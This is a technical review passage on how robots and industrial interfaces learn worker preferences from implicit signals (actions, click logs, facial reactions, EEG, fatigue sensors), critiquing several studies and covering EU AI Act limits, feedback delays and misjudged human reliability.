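Workers spend most of a shift on their own tasks rather than correcting a machine. They pick up parts in a certain order, clear the bench or let it fill up, and open some control panel pages more than others. These actions aren't directed at the robot, but they may show how the worker likes the job done. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback), a method for teaching a robot from such actions. PIE is meant for teams with fixed roles, such as a robot that fetches parts and a person who assembles them.

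### One set of weights for two reward functions

PIE assumes that the person and the robot each have a reward function:

person's reward = progress towards the goal + c × w·φ_H(state, person's action)

robot's reward = progress towards the goal + c × w·φ_R(state, robot's action)

The features φ_H and φ_R describe an action in terms that might matter to the person, such as whether it follows a certain order of parts or crowds the bench. The weights w express how much each feature matters, and the constant c sets the importance of preferences relative to the goal. The robot knows the goal and the features but not the weights. Because both formulas contain the same w, it can learn about its own reward by watching the person. Each round has four steps:

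1. The robot and the person each take an action.
2. The software records the person's action as preferred to everything else the person could have done at that moment.
3. The person may press a button. "Acceptable" marks the robot's action as preferred to all its alternatives, and "unacceptable" marks the alternatives as preferred to the action.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the whole record as probable as possible.

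Actions and button presses enter a single likelihood, which multiplies this fraction over all the records:

Σ exp(β × reward) over the preferred actions / Σ exp(β × reward) over all available actions

The same noisy-choice model uses the person's reward to model the person's actions and the robot's reward to model the button presses, with a separate β for each kind of feedback.

Suppose there is only one weight, for handling the gear before the seal, and it is either 1 or −1. All actions advance the job equally, and β and c are both 1. The worker has a gear and a seal on the bench and fits the gear first. The probability of this choice is 0.73 if the weight is 1 and 0.27 if it is −1, so it multiplies the odds that the weight is 1 by 2.7. The robot can now fetch another gear, a seal or a bolt. If it fetches the gear and the worker presses "acceptable", the odds rise by a factor of 3.7. If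 it fetches the seal and the worker presses "unacceptable", the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4, because the worker might have wanted the bolt.

PIE therefore treats an approval as strong evidence, perhaps too strong, since a worker may press "acceptable" for anything that isn't a nuisance, without preferring it to the alternatives. PIE also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward, so it would misinterpret a worker who fetches the housing first to save a walk later. Candon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for large steps that each bring their own reward.

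### Simulated cooks and real ones

The test task was making pizza. The robot passed the ingredients, and the person put them on. Six weights covered the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two covered how many ingredients could be on the workspace at once. In simulation, Candon and colleagues ran 100 collaborations of ten pizzas each and measured the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Averaged over three values of β, the error was 0.15 with both actions and buttons, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. With β at 1 and 10, using both reduced the error to 0.08 and 0.09.

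The worst result, 0.44, came from buttons alone at β = 0.1, but the set-up caused it. The simulated person pressed a button after every robot action and never made a mistake, while the software assumed the presses were almost random.

In a second simulation, using the wrong β for the person's actions significantly increased the error, especially when the software treated a careless person (β = 1) as a careful one (β = 10). This was probably because it then interpreted every slip as evidence of a preference. The β for the buttons mattered less. The error was 0.12 with β = 1 and 0.10 with β = 10, which was the better fit because the button presses were faultless. A wrong β also distorts the estimate of how much progress the person is willing to give up to have things done their way, as with comfort and output in the handover example.

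Then 21 people, most of them students, made pizzas with a real robot arm. Each person first made a practice pizza with a simple preference, and the software later used that pizza to estimate the person's β values. They then chose a preference from a list and made three more pizzas. The table shows the error in the weights and how often a robot using those weights would have failed to choose the best action.

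| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that departed from the best |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in weight error were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.07). Buttons alone did significantly worse than the average of the three conditions, but Candon and colleagues did not compare the conditions directly and advise caution. In the last column, actions alone did slightly better than the combination, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The study gives some support for learning from people's actions and very little for adding the buttons. The learning took place afterwards on recorded data, so no participant worked with a robot that had learned their preferences.

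### When the worker wants the opposite

None of these experiments tests whether people apply the same weights to themselves and to the robot. The simulated people did so by design, and the real participants chose from a list of preferences for the whole team.

A worker may always pick up the small parts and leave the heavy housings because the robot is there to lift them. PIE with a feature for weight would infer that handling heavy parts has low reward, so the robot would avoid them too. A designer who foresees this can give the feature opposite signs in φ_H and φ_R, but then the designer has specified by hand what the robot was supposed to learn.

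Evidence from driving suggests that people want machines to behave differently from themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles. One style was the student's own, though they didn't know this. The students tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own, and often believed that the style they preferred was theirs. A system that copied their short following distances would have made them uncomfortable, and asking them whether the car should drive as they do would not have revealed the problem.

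The software could fit one set of weights to the worker's actions and another to the button presses, then compare them, which PIE doesn't do. If the two sets clearly differ, the robot should use the one fitted to the presses, because the presses are about the robot's own behaviour.

A robot can also use a worker's preferences to predict what the worker will do, without adopting those preferences itself. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021) describes a system that has the worker do a short representative task first. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the worker's preference weights from that task, then predicts the order in which the worker will do the steps of the real assembly. A robot can then fetch a screwdriver just before the worker needs it. This requires the worker's preferences to carry over from the short task to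 the real one.

### From a log to a reward

Interface logs record far more actions than a robot's camera does, and they take little effort to collect. To fit a reward, software first divides the log into sessions. It treats each click as an action and each page as a state, often combined with the time spent there. Then it counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. A common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the probability of a path through the pages is proportional to exp(its total reward). It adjusts the reward's feature weights until the model's paths contain each feature as often, on average, as the recorded ones.

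In an early example, *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li and de Rijke (2017) used five months of logs from an archaeological museum. Visitors could look at three objects on each of eight topics. With three classes of viewing time (up to 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds, and longer), this gave 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 states. The actions were the eight topics. Of about 21,000 sessions, 4,694 contained both interactions and the visitor's age, and they fitted separate rewards for adults and children.

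Food had the highest weight in both groups. Death had a weight of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which Li and de Rijke explain by children's curiosity about scary things. The weights don't support this explanation well. Every state has exactly one topic and one object position, so adding 1 to all the topic weights and subtracting 1 from all the position weights changes no reward. Topic weights can therefore be compared only within a group, and death ranks sixth of eight topics for children and seventh for adults. Each topic also had its own station in the museum, so a high weight may mean that the station was near the entrance.

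A more general problem is how the model treats time. It assumes that visitors choose only the topic and that how long they stay is random, with probabilities set by the frequencies in the log. Spending two minutes looking at a bronze helmet is therefore not treated as the visitor's choice. The study was a first demonstration that the method could run on real logs, and it did not check the inferred rewards against what visitors said they liked.

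### Changing the interface to suit the reward

Once a system has a reward function for its users, it can change its own responses to help them get more reward. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) do this in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* by swapping the roles of user and interface. While the software infers the reward, the user is the agent and the interface is the environment. Then the interface becomes the agent. Its state is the current page plus the user's click, its action is the page it shows next, and its reward is the one inferred for the user. Users learn the new interface and produce new logs, and the cycle repeats.

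The first test used simulated interfaces with 64 pages, a quarter of which were worth one point to the user. When each click could lead to eight different pages, the average value of the interface to its users rose from 1.98 to 4.04, close to the 4.21 that the method reached with the true reward. The value still reached 3.83 when users had a 60% chance of not taking their best action at each step. With 32 possible pages after each click, the value rose only from 1.50 to 2.45, although 4.21 was again possible with the true reward. As the interface improved, users' paths became more alike, so the logs contained less information about pages off those paths.

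Li and colleagues' study involved no real users, and two of its assumptions fit a factory badly. They treat continued use as a sign that people benefit from the system, but a plant operator has to keep using the control panel however bad it is. They also assume that users want roughly the same things, whereas a maintenance technician and a shift supervisor may use the same screen for different purposes.

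Optimising an interface in this way might also remove a step that users dislike but need. If operators always rush through the confirmation page before a shutdown, the inferred reward for that page may be low. Li and colleagues allow for obligatory steps, such as entering payment details before booking a hotel, by limiting which pages can follow which. In a plant, such limits would prevent the optimised interface from skipping required steps.

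### Screens that adapt to the operator

Some adaptive interfaces predict the user's next action without learning a reward function. In *Exploring the transformation of user interactions to Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces*, Carrera-Rivera, Reguera-Bakhache and colleagues (2023) built a web app that imitates the control panel of an industrial food mixer. They logged 10,608 interactions by 24 users and trained Markov chains to predict the next click from the last one, two or three. On held-out data, about 90% of the relevant elements were among the top three suggestions. The app then carries out the predicted step, displays a message, and lets the user switch the assistance off.

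This method predicts operators' habits, including bad ones. If most operators open the recipe page by mistake on their way to the temperature page, the app will open the recipe page for them. A reward function could in principle assign the value to the temperature page and lead operators straight there, though an inverse method may also assign value to a detour that everybody makes. The test was offline, so it doesn't show whether operators would accept the help. A live version should also mark the clicks made by the software, or the chain will soon learn from its own predictions.

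A reward for an adaptive screen can combine what most people like with what one person likes. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for the Intelligent Adaptation of User Interfaces*, proposed

R = (1 − σ) × general trend + σ × individual preference

and tested their framework in simulation, with predicted user engagement as the reward. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and Fernández-Diego (2025), in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, then fitted a separate preference model to each of 33 computer science students. The students compared four-second clips of a course-booking app and a trip planner that changed their layout, font size, colours, menus and amount of text. Each student's answers adjusted a general reward for engagement, and the software trained a separate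 policy for each student on the result.

Every student then used one app in its adaptive form and the other in a fixed form. Average satisfaction was 6.90 out of 10 with the adaptive app and 5.93 with the fixed one (p < 0.001), and average engagement was 3.41 and 3.18 out of 5 (p = 0.016). An earlier study by the group, in which the experimenter's preferences shaped the interface for everyone, had found no significant difference. This suggests that adapting the interface to each person separately helps, but the new study didn't include an adaptive interface with a shared model, so the improvement could come from adaptation in general rather than from personal feedback.

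The students also had to give this feedback deliberately, which took time. They gave 8,356 answers, about 253 each, which means over half an hour of watching clips if they saw each one in full. Few plants would ask every operator to do this to improve a menu.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, found a more modest use for ordinary clicks. They had 25 people choose videos, sounds and head movements for a small household robot from lists of up to 100 options. People tried some options and ignored the rest. A trial doesn't mean that the person liked the option, only that it seemed worth a look, so the software doesn't infer a reward from it. Instead, it learns features that place two tried options, or two ignored ones, closer together than a tried and an ignored one. For each such set of three it minimises

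max(0, distance within the pair − distance to the odd one out + margin)

When 42 other people ranked robot behaviours, the software learned their preferences from fewer answers with these features than with features derived from the recordings alone. The clicks helped identify which differences between options matter to people, and the rankings showed what each person preferred. An operator screen that used clicks this way could need fewer deliberate comparisons from workers without treating every click as approval.

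### A long pause on an alarm page

Suppose an operator opens an alarm page and clicks nothing for 90 seconds. The log is the same whether the operator is reading useful instructions, doesn't understand them, or has left to look at the pump.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting where such pauses are likely. In a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, 47 people handled alarms in scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one scenario, the operator had to contact a supervisor, who explained that the fault needed someone on site. An operator making such a call may be acting correctly without leaving any trace in the screen log.

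These possibilities call for different changes to the reward:

| Reason for the pause | Change to the page's reward | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Raise it | Eyes on the instructions, then the correct next step |
| Confusion | Lower it | Eyes on the screen, then pages opened and closed in quick succession |
| Absence | None | No eyes on the screen, or nobody in the chair |
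| A phone call, or waiting for a slow valve | None | The phone record, or a change of setting just before the pause |

A system that simply rewards long viewing times would favour the page that confuses people most. Ignoring all pauses would be safer but would discard the evidence that a page is hard to understand.

In an example with invented figures, interest, confusion and absence are equally probable after 90 seconds. An eye tracker detects a gaze on the screen 95% of the time when the operator is present and, through errors, 5% of the time when the operator is absent. If it detects no gaze, the probability of absence rises from 0.33 to 0.90. If it detects a gaze, absence becomes unlikely, but interest and confusion remain equally probable at 0.49 each. The software needs the next clicks to distinguish between them, because the operator is present in both cases. If confused operators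 jump between pages 70% of the time and the others 10% of the time, a jump raises the probability of confusion to 0.87.

Abbas and colleagues recorded much of the data needed for such a calculation. Their participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and the software logged which alarms they silenced or acknowledged and which procedures and plant diagrams they opened. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a sequence of observations, to predict from the plant and screen logs whether an operator would fail to cope. But the operators' behaviour did not change the reward used to train the part of the system that recommended control settings. That reward was a hand-designed proxy, the total distance of the process variables from their set points.

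Pauses are hard to interpret at the workbench too, even for a robot that learns no reward. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots to help with assembly by imitating demonstrations in which a second person steered the arm. The robot sometimes offered a tool before the worker was ready. It planned 16 movements, or 1.6 seconds, at a time. A sequence of that length recorded just before a handover began with waiting and ended with the arm moving towards the worker, although the camera still showed the worker busy. Having the robot replan more often reduced these false starts but couldn't eliminate them. Xu and colleagues added a correction that adjusts the arm's movements as the robot runs, without retraining. In a study with 16 people, the work was faster and there were fewer failures with this correction than with frequent replanning. The worker's outstretched hand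 was the useful extra observation, and the robot had to be kept from moving until the hand appeared.

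## Facial reactions, brain signals and body sensors

People also react to a machine without touching anything. They frown, their pulse rises, or their brain registers that a robot arm has moved the wrong way. Sensors can record these reactions while the worker's hands are busy, but the raw video frames or voltages must then be turned into a reward, usually in two stages.

Researchers first collect reactions to events whose value they already know. They use these to train a decoder, a program that predicts a task quantity such as reward or error from the reaction alone. They then run the decoder where that quantity is unknown and use its output to train a policy or choose between policies. The method works only if a reaction means the same thing in both settings.

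### Faces watching a driverless taxi

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a cartoon bus drive around a grid. The bus earned $6 for each passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' own pay depended on the bus's earnings, which gave them a reason to want it to earn a high reward. The bus kept switching between three plans, two of which sent it toward roadblocks or parked cars, so the observers had many bad events to react to. They knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that a machine would learn from them.

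Software measured the position of each person's head and the activity of their facial muscles 30 times a second. A neural network used the measurements from the moment of an event onwards to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. The network received no information about the game, so researchers could try it on another task.

Faces were hard to read. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones. Smiles were common but had little connection with either, though several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Six of the study's authors also tried to rank the three objects by watching the faces, without knowing which object was which, and only one did significantly better than chance.

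A weak decoder can still be useful if the software combines many reactions. The three rewards can be assigned to the three objects in six ways, and after each event the software uses the decoder's output to update the probability of each assignment by Bayes' rule. Suppose the decoder outputs probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5 after every passenger pick-up (invented figures). One pick-up raises the probability that passengers are worth +6 from 0.33 to 0.50, and four raise it to 0.87. This assumes that the reactions are independent, which is false if someone smiles nervously throughout.

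On sessions held back from training, the decoder ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). Ten new people then each watched one live session in which the bus adjusted its driving to their facial reactions. In nine sessions, the bus collected more reward than a random policy would. In seven, the reward function rated most probable at the end was one that leads to the best driving. A random policy is a weak baseline, but the bus improved without anyone deliberately teaching it.

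To test transfer, 14 of the original 17 people watched a real robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin. The arm repeated eight programmed movements. A movement was worth +2 if it binned a can, −1 if it binned anything else and 0 if it binned nothing. The researchers used the taxi decoder to score how positive each face looked, averaged the scores over all observers and ranked the movements. The ranking agreed with the true order at a Kendall's τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

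The decoder transferred to a new task, though with people whose reactions it had been trained on, and the arm did not learn from the result. The observers also had money at stake and nothing else to look at. A worker fitting a gear into a housing is looking at the gear, so a frown may be a reaction to the gear rather than to the robot. Cui and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### The brain's response to a mistake

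Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through small metal discs on the scalp. When a person recognises an error, whether their own or a machine's, a characteristic wave called an error-related potential appears in the recording, typically within a second. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that errors people see, hear or feel all produce this wave. In tests with five people, they trained a decoder on one simple computer game and used it on another without retraining.

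Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used the error response as a robot's only source of reward. To train the decoder, they had each person watch a robot arm follow commands shown on a screen. In each session, the arm made 80 correct movements and 10 deliberately wrong ones. After four sessions, the person used hand gestures to tell the arm to go left, right or forward. The robot was not given the gestures' meanings. After the arm's movement was chosen, the software checked two overlapping stretches of live EEG. The reward was 1 if neither contained an error response and 0 otherwise. For each new gesture, the algorithm picked the movement with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for movements whose rewards were uncertain.

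Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on wrong and on right movements, was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. Of the real arm's 60 movements, 92% were correct, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With the simulated arm, mistakes fell significantly from the first half of the session to the second.

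Part of this success came from training the algorithm before each session on another person's gestures, three of each kind, with perfect feedback. The researchers skipped this step for one participant and report that learning remained stable. The decoder also worked much better for some people than for others. With the real arm, it detected every error for five of the seven people but only 50% and 57% of errors for the other two, and the arm made the most mistakes with them.

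### False alarms when errors are rare

A decoder with a balanced accuracy of 90% can still produce mostly false alarms in a factory where errors are rare. With the real arm, Kim and colleagues' decoder detected 87% of errors and correctly passed 93% of right movements. If a production robot made 1,000 movements and 20 were wrong, the decoder would catch about 17 of the errors but also flag 7% of the 980 good movements, or about 69. About four out of five alarms would therefore be false.

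The experiment didn't have this problem because its robot was still learning and got about 8% of its movements wrong. At that rate, real and false alarms are about equally common. As the robot improves, each alarm is less likely to be real. Below an error rate of about 7%, false alarms outnumber real ones, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would mostly interrupt correct movements.

Learning from averages is safer. With these success rates, a right movement earns 0.93 on average and a wrong one 0.13, so the algorithm can still tell them apart after enough repetitions. The price is time. To separate a way of moving that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, a robot would need about 200 repetitions of each, compared with about 70 if it could see the errors directly. (Here the difference in average reward is twice its standard error.)

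More repetitions don't help if the false-alarm rate depends on what the robot does. A fast handover may make the worker turn their head, which disturbs the recording. If this raises the false-alarm rate to 30%, a good fast handover gets an average reward of 0.70, while a good slow one gets 0.93. The robot will learn to be slow, and the designer will wrongly conclude from the brain signals that the worker dislikes fast handovers.

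### Recorded brains and a simulated arm

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The EEG data came from 12 people recorded in an earlier experiment with a different robot. A neural network estimated the probability p of an error response in each recording, and 1 − p became part of the arm's reward, alongside points for success and penalties for collisions. The network's accuracy was usually 70% to 90%, but for some people it was barely better than chance.

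The comparison was with two rewards that used no brain signals. The sparse reward contained only the points for success and the collision penalties. The dense one added a hand-written score for staying close to an ideal path. These are the averages for the last third of training:

| Reward | Success rate | Distance from the ideal path (lower is better) | Path efficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
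| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The decoded signal clearly helped an arm that otherwise learned nothing. Kim, Shin and Lee call its performance comparable to that of the dense reward. That is generous, since the success rate was 0.39 with the decoded signal and 0.54 with the dense reward, though results varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. They also attribute the arm's less efficient paths to people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles, but the experiment can't support this because none of the 12 people ever saw the arm. Some rule must have determined which of the arm's movements triggered a recorded error response, and the paper doesn't explain it. The arm learned that rule from feedback that contained realistic decoder errors. The study is good evidence that an arm can learn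 despite such errors, but it doesn't show what people want from the arm.

### Fatigue and what to do about it

Heart rate, skin temperature and movement are easier to record at work than EEG. In *Wearable network for multilevel physical fatigue prediction in manufacturing workers*, Mohapatra, Aravind and colleagues (2024) fitted each of 43 people with six soft sensors on the chest and arms. The participants then laid composite sheets in a mould or tied bundles of wire for about an hour. Weighted vests and wrist weights tired them faster. Between rounds they rated their fatigue from 0 to 10, and a model learned to predict these ratings from the sensor data and personal details such as age and weight.

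Most of these 43 people were university students in a laboratory, with an average age of 25, although the survey by Pereira and colleagues describes them as workers in a real plant. The study measured transfer to new individuals and found that the model performed about 21% better for people whose data had been part of the training, but the survey attributes the poor transfer to differences between demographic groups.

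The predictions were rough even for familiar people, with an average error of 2.27 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For comparison, always answering 5 would give an average error of 2.5 if the ratings were spread evenly across the scale, though they weren't. The model's training penalised underestimates of fatigue more than overestimates, which is sensible for a safety tool and cut the share of underestimates from 71% to 38%.

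Newer work hasn't yet closed the gap between laboratory and factory. *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* (Urrea, 2026) reports 89.3% accuracy in distinguishing three levels of fatigue, but the operators were simulated. Adding three facts about the context that required no sensor improved balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points, almost as much as measuring muscle activity did (7 points).

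Even a perfect fatigue meter would measure only how tired a worker is, not what they want. A worker with a fatigue score of 8 out of 10 may want to slow the robot down, take a break, or keep up the pace and go home on time. If an engineer built a reward by subtracting points for fatigue, the highest-reward policy might be to give the worker nothing to do. The fatigue score is more useful as an input to a reward model that learns from ratings or overrides, because the model can then learn what the worker prefers at each level of fatigue.

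### Predicting who wants the heating on

A decoder can learn wishes if people state their wishes during training. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used recordings of 14 people who wore sensors in everyday life and voted on whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. A separate model for each person learned to predict the votes from heart rate, skin temperature, the temperature near the body and, in most versions, the weather. It then supplied a controller's reward:

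reward = w × P(no change wanted) − penalties for large adjustments, frequent switching and energy use

The models predicted about 70% of later votes correctly on average, with results for individuals ranging from 39% to 93%. The 93% result showed no agreement beyond chance, because a model can score that highly by almost always predicting "no change" for someone who rarely wants a change.

A controller that used only the immediate reward achieved an average predicted comfort of 0.70, but another that left the temperature alone 98% of the time still achieved 0.67. The personal models that supplied the reward also produced these comfort scores, so if a model was wrong about someone, the controller could score well by acting on the error. The recordings contained no room temperatures or thermostat settings, and the controllers acted on a simulated heating system. Ihianle and colleagues acknowledge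 this. The study shows how to connect bodily signals to a heating controller, and the next step would be to find out whether the 14 people would have been more comfortable.

### Wearing the sensors at work

Sensors that work in a laboratory can fail on a busy worker. Pereira and colleagues consider EEG less useful in industry because it needs special equipment, is intrusive and is sensitive to movement. Even in the gesture experiment, where people mostly sat still, Kim and colleagues excluded one participant whose electrode cap slipped during a break. Mohapatra and colleagues used their fatigue sensors in two factories and lost a quarter of the data to sweat and poor skin contact. They added tape to hold the sensors in place. Of the three factory participants who filled in the survey, most found the sensors unobtrusive.

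Some factory workers were also reluctant to report high fatigue. The researchers suspect that they didn't want to attract management's attention, which is a reasonable fear if the same data could affect shifts or contracts. A model trained on these cautious ratings will learn to underestimate fatigue, for example by predicting 5 out of 10 for an exhausted worker.

Consent is harder to obtain on a factory floor than in a study, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing, while study participants can simply leave. Telling workers what the camera is for may also change their behaviour. The people who watched the taxi reacted naturally partly because they didn't know that a machine would learn from their faces. The researchers explained the purpose only afterwards, which would be wrong for an employer to do. Workers who know the purpose may frown deliberately to slow the line down,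 and Cui and colleagues list such reactions among the risks of their method. They also warn that a decoder may work worse for people unlike those in its training data, who in their case were 20 years old on average.

A plant can reduce the privacy risk by processing the signals on the machine, deleting the recordings and keeping the results out of personnel files. It should also let workers switch the sensors off and give feedback through ratings or a button instead.

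### Emotion inference under the EU AI Act

The European Union bans some of these systems at work. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except those intended for medical or safety reasons. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban appears to cover emotions but not intentions, although the Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes both.

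Under the European Commission's guidelines, software may note that a job candidate is smiling but not conclude that the candidate is happy, an example given in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). Keystrokes and posture, unlike written text, count as biometric data, so software may not infer emotions from them either. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that fatigue and pain are physical states rather than emotions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of detecting a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents.

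The rule plausibly applies to the signals in this field as follows. Uncertain cases would need legal advice, and plant operators should check for later amendments.

| Signal and use | Does the ban plausibly apply? |
|---|---|
| Inferring from a face that a worker is annoyed with the robot | Yes |
| Converting a face directly into a reward, as EMPATHIC does | Probably; the software names no emotion, but the reward stands for how pleased the person is |
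| Inferring frustration from typing rhythm or posture | Yes |
| Detecting from EEG that a worker noticed an error | Unclear; noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion |
| Inferring stress from heart rate or skin conductance | Unclear; it depends on whether "stress" means physical strain or a feeling |
| Estimating physical fatigue | No |
| Predicting from skin temperature that someone wants more heat | Probably not |
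| Ratings, button presses and written comments | No |

The safety exception depends on what the system is for. A camera that stops the arm when a worker looks frightened has a safety purpose. If the plant also uses the camera's output to find the fastest handover that workers will tolerate, the exception probably doesn't cover that use. Asking workers to rate the handovers would provide the same information without inferring anyone's emotions.

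## Errors, delays and gaps in the feedback

Ratings can be wrong in many of the same ways as facial data, and the damage depends largely on whether the errors are random. Suppose two workers both prefer fast handovers. One presses the wrong button 40% of the time, at random. The other presses slow 60% of the time because that button is closer. In the earlier two-button calculation with β = 1, each extra press of one button over the other multiplies the odds in favour of that preference by about 2.7. After ten presses, six fast and four slow, the system gives the first worker's true preference a probability of 0.88. After 100 in the same proportion, the odds in its favour are about 485 million to one. The second worker's presses make the system equally confident in the wrong preference.

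More data would have helped only with the first worker. For the second, someone has to move the button or add its position to the model.

### Late signals

By the time a worker presses a button to disapprove of a movement, the robot arm is already doing something else. Software that blames the latest action will therefore blame the wrong one again and again. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this in TAMER by spreading each press over the preceding moments. Each time step gets a share of the credit or blame equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it:

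credit for a step = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the time the step lasted

Here x is the time before the press, and f is the probability density of the person's delay. In one of their tasks, a step lasted about 0.15 seconds and the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. For a handover robot with the same timing, one press would be divided like this:

| What the arm did | Time before the press | Overlap with the delay window | Credit |
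|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the gripper | 0 to 0.15 s | None | 0 |
| Slowed down | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Swung towards the worker | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Lowered the gear | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The software compares the press with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for these steps. Suppose all the predictions are 0, the press counts as −1 and each action has its own weight in the model. With a step size of 0.5, the weights for swinging and lowering fall by about 0.19, the weight for slowing down falls by 0.125, and the weight for opening the gripper stays the same.

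If the swing was the real fault, this press also penalizes two movements that were not at fault. But other presses will follow different sequences, and the swing will be in the window more often than any other movement. The correction therefore turns a systematic error into a mostly random one, which averages out unless the arm always lowers the gear just before it swings.

In Knox and Stone's experiment, 19 people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley this way. On average, the cars collected more reward over the whole run than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned without people. Knox and Stone did not repeat this task without the delay correction, so the result doesn't show how much the correction helped.

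Nobody seems to know the best shape for the delay window. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the question largely unexplored and notes that many systems use a uniform distribution. In *GUIDE* (2024), people give continuous feedback by hovering a mouse over a scale, and the software assumes the same constant delay for everyone. But a worker holding a housing may take much longer to react than someone with a finger on the button. In the GAINS study, the same operator's intervention times for the same video often differed by more than a third of a second. A plant could measure its workers' delays by having the robot make a few harmless mistakes on purpose.

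Some signals arrive before the action they refer to. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, points out that people mix feedback on past actions with guidance about the next one. If a worker nods as the arm starts to move down, the nod may mean "go on", but a system whose feedback window covers only past actions will credit whatever came before.

### Misjudging how reliable people are

A careless worker with a true β of 0.2 presses the wrong one of the two buttons 45% of the time. After one wrong press, software that assumes β = 5 assigns a 99% probability to the wrong preference. Software that assumes 0.2 assigns it only 55%, and a few more presses can change the estimate. Assuming too low a β does less harm. If the worker is careful and the software assumes 0.2, it needs 15 presses to reach 95%, when one would have been enough.

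Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations that overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. Simulated people with different levels of reliability (β) gave five demonstrations, comparisons or stops on small grids. One version of the software always used β = 1, another first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about four known reward functions, and a third used the true value. When people were very unreliable, the fixed β led to much worse results than the estimated one, which did about as well as the true value. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, the fixed value did little harm.

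Their Proposition 3 shows why slips matter so much at high β. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best by some amount, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × amount). For a difference of one point, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5, so a single slip at high β can almost rule out the true reward.

Another of their results, Proposition 1, is too strong. It states that if the person never errs, the true reward is a most likely explanation whatever β the software assumes. Suppose slow handovers are really better by one point, and a rival hypothesis makes them better by three. At β = 1, each press of the slow button has a probability of 0.95 under the rival and 0.73 under the truth, so if a worker always presses slow, the rival is the more likely explanation. Slow handovers are better under both hypotheses, though, so the error doesn't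 matter when the robot only has to choose between the buttons.

It does matter when the system adds the learned reward to something it measures. In the earlier comfort and output example, assuming β = 0.2 raised the estimate of the worker's preference to 6.9 points, enough to slow the line. Ghosal and colleagues chose from a fixed set of 1,000 reward functions, which limits this kind of inflation. Their advice to err on the low side when setting β is therefore sound for deciding what a worker prefers but riskier for deciding how much output to give up for it.

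A wrong β can also make the software choose the wrong questions. In one of their simulations, people were very good at comparing movements (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrating them (β = 0.1). Choosing questions as if β were 1 for every type of feedback made the learned reward noticeably worse.

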